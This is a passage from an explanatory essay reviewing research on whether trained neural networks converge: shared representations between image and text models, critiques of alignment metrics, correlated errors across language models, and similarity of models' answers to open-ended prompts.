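| The same theorem for two universal priors | A computable source generates the data | Predictions on the data stream, except on a set of sequences with probability zero |
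| The same theorem for computable mixtures | Both use the same list of sources, and one of them generates the data | Predictions on the data stream, with probability 1 |
| Natural latents theorem | The learners already agree about the observables, and their latents explain the connection between them | Concepts that are natural latents, up to translation |

Two learners who consider the same sources possible will come to make nearly the same predictions, which is roughly what the natural latents theorem assumes. Any natural latents in their shared data would then translate between the learners' models. However, Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for learners who agree exactly on observables, and merging reaches exact agreement only in the limit.

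None of the theorems guarantees that learners will agree about inputs that never appear in the stream. They guarantee agreement about what is true only for claims about the stream, such as the colour of all the ravens in it. Alice and Bob could watch pairs of tosses forever without agreeing on whether there are two coins.

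## Measurements of agreement among trained models

The best-known claim of agreement among trained networks is about their internal representations. A network turns each input into a list of numbers at every layer, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. The name compares the pictures and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

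### Counting shared neighbours

The lists of two networks can have different lengths, and the same position can mean different things in each, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places closest together. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use photographs and their captions. In the invented example below, each model picks the two nearest neighbours of each of six items. The photographs of the wolf and the sledge both show snow.

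| Item | Vision model's neighbours | Language model's neighbours | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, sledge | dog, cat | 1 |
| Sledge | wolf, car | car, bus | 1 |
| Car | bus, sledge | bus, sledge | 2 |
| Bus | car, sledge | car, sledge | 2 |

The models share 10 of 12 neighbours, so their alignment score is 0.83. Two models that picked neighbours at random would score 0.4 on average, because each would pick two of the five possible neighbours for each item. With $n$ items and $k$ neighbours per item, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$.

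The main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, which gives a chance level of about 0.01. The highest scores were around 0.16, so even the best-aligned models shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference between the models.

Huh and colleagues put more weight on the trend. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. They also compared 78 vision models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more from each other.

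### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. First, fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few. Second, if there is a single best representation, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express it. Third, networks are biased toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this bias gets stronger with size, so large networks would tend to arrive at the same solution among the many that fit.

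By the counting argument, training on more tasks doesn't by itself make networks agree about new inputs. A shared simplicity bias could produce such agreement, provided the networks have similar measures of simplicity, so it is the proposed cause most relevant to the idea of a common reference machine. But the comparisons between models don't isolate its effect, because larger models are often also trained on more data.

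Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. They consider learners that are trained to tell observations that occur close together from observations that don't. With enough data, the similarity that such a learner assigns to two events $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If each event has a probability of 0.1 and they occur together with a probability of 0.05, this is $\log 5$. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only text would arrive at the same value if every event corresponded to exactly one picture and one sentence.

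Real pictures and sentences don't correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. They expect that the less information two kinds of data share, the less their representations can align. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions gave higher alignment scores.

### Correcting for the size of the models

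Some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One of the two reasons Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each input. The widest models in their comparison had eight times as many values per input as there were inputs, which makes chance correlations likely. This especially affects scores that compare all the inputs at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). For unrelated representations of width $d$ compared on $n$ inputs, the CKA score grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$.

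The other reason is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 40 layers form 960 pairs of layers, and the highest of 960 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the images. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the highest score again and repeat this many times. If $\tau$ is the level that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

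$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

or zero if the original score $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly alignment correlated with the language model's ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that networks converge on local relationships (which inputs are close to which) but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

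The correction greatly weakens the trend in CKA, from a correlation of 0.86 to 0.45, but doesn't fully remove it. Shuffling is also an easy baseline to beat, because a corrected score above zero shows only that two models respond to something the matching images and captions have in common, which could be as little as the broad subject.

### Neighbours and distances

The two kinds of score differ both in scale and in how they treat distance. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are closest, not on how far apart they are. For example, if one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both. CKA depends on the numbers themselves. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests relationships and distances separately, each at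 a local and a global scale.

For global relationships, they connect all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length and count the links that two models' trees share. They then give each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how closely the models agree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_1 - \log D_2|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two distances after rescaling, and $\tau$ is now a number that sets how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau = 1$ but less than 0.0001 for $\tau = 0.01$.

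You et al. found that relationships between items became more similar across models as the models grew, at both local and global scales, and that this trend weakened when the test required closer agreement about distances. The local-global distinction may therefore matter less than Gröger et al. thought. But the tree is only partly a global measure, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. The strictest settings also require almost identical distances, which even two quite similar models might not have.

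### Larger collections of images

With only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may have few other cars to match, so both models pick the same ones. In a larger collection, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the 1,024 queries and adding up to 15 million items to search.

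| Number of neighbours | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The scores remain far above chance, but the models now agree on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Two pairs of models that use the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more items doesn't by itself explain the fall. One pair is a smaller and a larger version of the same language model, which would be expected to agree. The other pair is a better control because it is two vision models with different training methods.

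The score between images and text stays stable if the number of neighbours is kept at 1 per cent of the collection. With 15 million items, this means comparing sets of 150,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues therefore think the original test, with ten neighbours out of 1,024, measured only coarse agreement about categories. The same applies to the local agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction. The link with language ability also disappeared when the test used ten neighbours out of a million, but returned when it used 1 per cent.

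Koepke and colleagues then checked whether the trend continued in 55 newer language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

Richer captions narrow the gap between images and text but don't close it. In tests with captions of up to 500 words, the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also compared how models ranked all the distances between images. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models, which Koepke and colleagues attribute to differences in fine detail. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the higher figure of 77 to 85 per cent within single categories, where only fine detail matters.

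There is still good evidence that image and text models group things into similar broad categories, and that the more capable models in the original study agreed more closely. The evidence doesn't show that the models are approaching the same representation.

### Video, sound, action and the brain

Tests on other kinds of data give mixed results. Gröger and colleagues found that local alignment between video and language models rose with the language model's size, but only for the larger video models. Koepke and colleagues found a slight upward trend for video and almost none for sound.

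Huh and colleagues noted that robotics showed less convergence than vision and language. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) reports that two separately trained models, one that recognises actions and one that performs them, became aligned during training and were more aligned on tasks they completed successfully. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compares vision models with human brain scans. The models that classified images more accurately were more similar to each other, and similarity between models correlated with similarity to the brain recordings. This comparison is interesting because brains aren't trained the way neural networks are, but the people in the scanner and the models both saw pictures that people chose to take.

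Even high agreement scores wouldn't show what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the "disjunction problem" from the philosophy of mind. An internal state that occurs both for horses and for cows seen in the dark might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or the wider class "horse or cow in the dark". Finding the same state in two networks wouldn't show which of these it represents.

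*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The formula for the idealised world gives a more precise target, but only if pictures and sentences match one to one. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers still don't agree on what models are converging to.

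### When models give the same wrong answer

Two accurate models will often agree because both give the correct answer, so their agreement on wrong answers is more informative about what else they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results, covering over 350 language models, to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

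| Source of results | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard agreed more often than random choice would predict, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on the second. Errors were also correlated in a smaller test in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

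Random choice is a weak baseline because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose that 70 per cent of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20 per cent to another and 10 per cent to a third. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities agree 54 per cent of the time, since $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$. Such a skew would explain most of the excess agreement on Helm, but not why both models tend to choose the same wrong option.

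Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. On the HuggingFace data, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, by about 5 points on HuggingFace and 13.5 points on Helm when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

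The effect of accuracy fits the idea that capable models converge, even in their mistakes. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and accurate models are more likely to give the true answer.

Models from different companies may also have undisclosed connections. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

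Shared errors make it risky to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, this method overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because errors they shared with it counted as correct.

### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

When models respond alike to a request that has no correct answer, the reason can't be that they are all correct. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 language models and reported 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They used a separate model to convert the responses into lists of numbers and measured their similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending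 on the pair. In one case, two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

For comparison, responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two relevant answers to the same prompt would score higher than this. They instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of Jiang's range.

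Some excess similarity remained. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61 per cent for one sampling method, but they were testing how much each model repeats itself, so their figure is weaker evidence that different models agree with each other.

Counting ideas gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of 2,150 responses from 43 of the models in the original study, 90 per cent compared time to a river, as did 81 per cent of 750 responses from 15 newer models. Jiang and colleagues had described a second, smaller group of responses about weaving, but only 3 per cent of the 2,150 responses belonged to it.

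The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a common human choice. Neither study has a usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who did include people and found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. This suggests that models copy popular human answers and also give a narrower range of answers than people do.

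The agreement also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models for startling images or told them to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. So part of the agreement comes from the answers the models give by default.

### World, data or architecture

Models could agree because they learn about the same world, have similar training data, or get similar biases from their architectures and training methods. Most of the studies above vary several of these at once, but a few comparisons keep something fixed.

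| Comparison | Kept the same | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks trained on two sets of photographs | Convolutional design | Training photographs | One network's layers work in the other with a small adapter |
| CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, before and after further training | Starting model | Further training on image categories | Alignment with language models falls |
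| Short and long captions | Both models | Detail in the captions | Alignment rises, then levels off |
| Pairs of language models | Questions and, statistically, accuracy | Company and architecture | Shared errors are more common within a company or architecture |

The first comparison, from a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi that Huh and colleagues describe, shows that networks trained on different images can agree. They could agree because both training sets contain ordinary photographs of the same world, or because of how the networks are designed. The CLIP result shows that training data and objectives can change alignment without a change of architecture. Longer captions raise alignment even when the models stay the same, so any score depends partly on the test material.

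Structure in the world plausibly explains why image and text models share broad categories. Koepke and colleagues point out that we would also expect shared categories from overlapping internet data. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both kinds of data reflect human interests as well as the world.

Shared data is a better explanation when models make the same mistakes or use the same stock metaphors. Two models trained on the same misconception can repeat it whatever their architecture. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and training on text written by other models as possible causes, along with the later training that makes models helpful, but don't test them.

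Shared architecture probably contributes too. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to build similar systems, partly because some designs suit the available hardware. But the 7.6-point effect in Kim and colleagues' regression doesn't measure architecture alone, because models with the same architecture may also share training data or derive from the same trained model. In the same regression, average models that share neither company nor architecture still agree on roughly 40 per cent of their joint errors.

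None of this requires a common reference machine. The merging theorem shows that learners with different priors can come to agree on data they have in common. Models with different biases could therefore still learn the same broad categories and the same popular errors. The differences between image and text models don't rule out a common machine either, because those models learned from different data.

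A better test would be to train different architectures on the same data and compare their answers to questions the data leave open. If they agreed much more than the data could explain, that would be evidence of a shared bias. Goldblum and colleagues' two image networks are a small example. After training on the same pictures, the networks differed in accuracy by 22 points, so they disagreed on at least a fifth of the new images. No study described here has run this test on large language models, whose developers rarely publish their training data.
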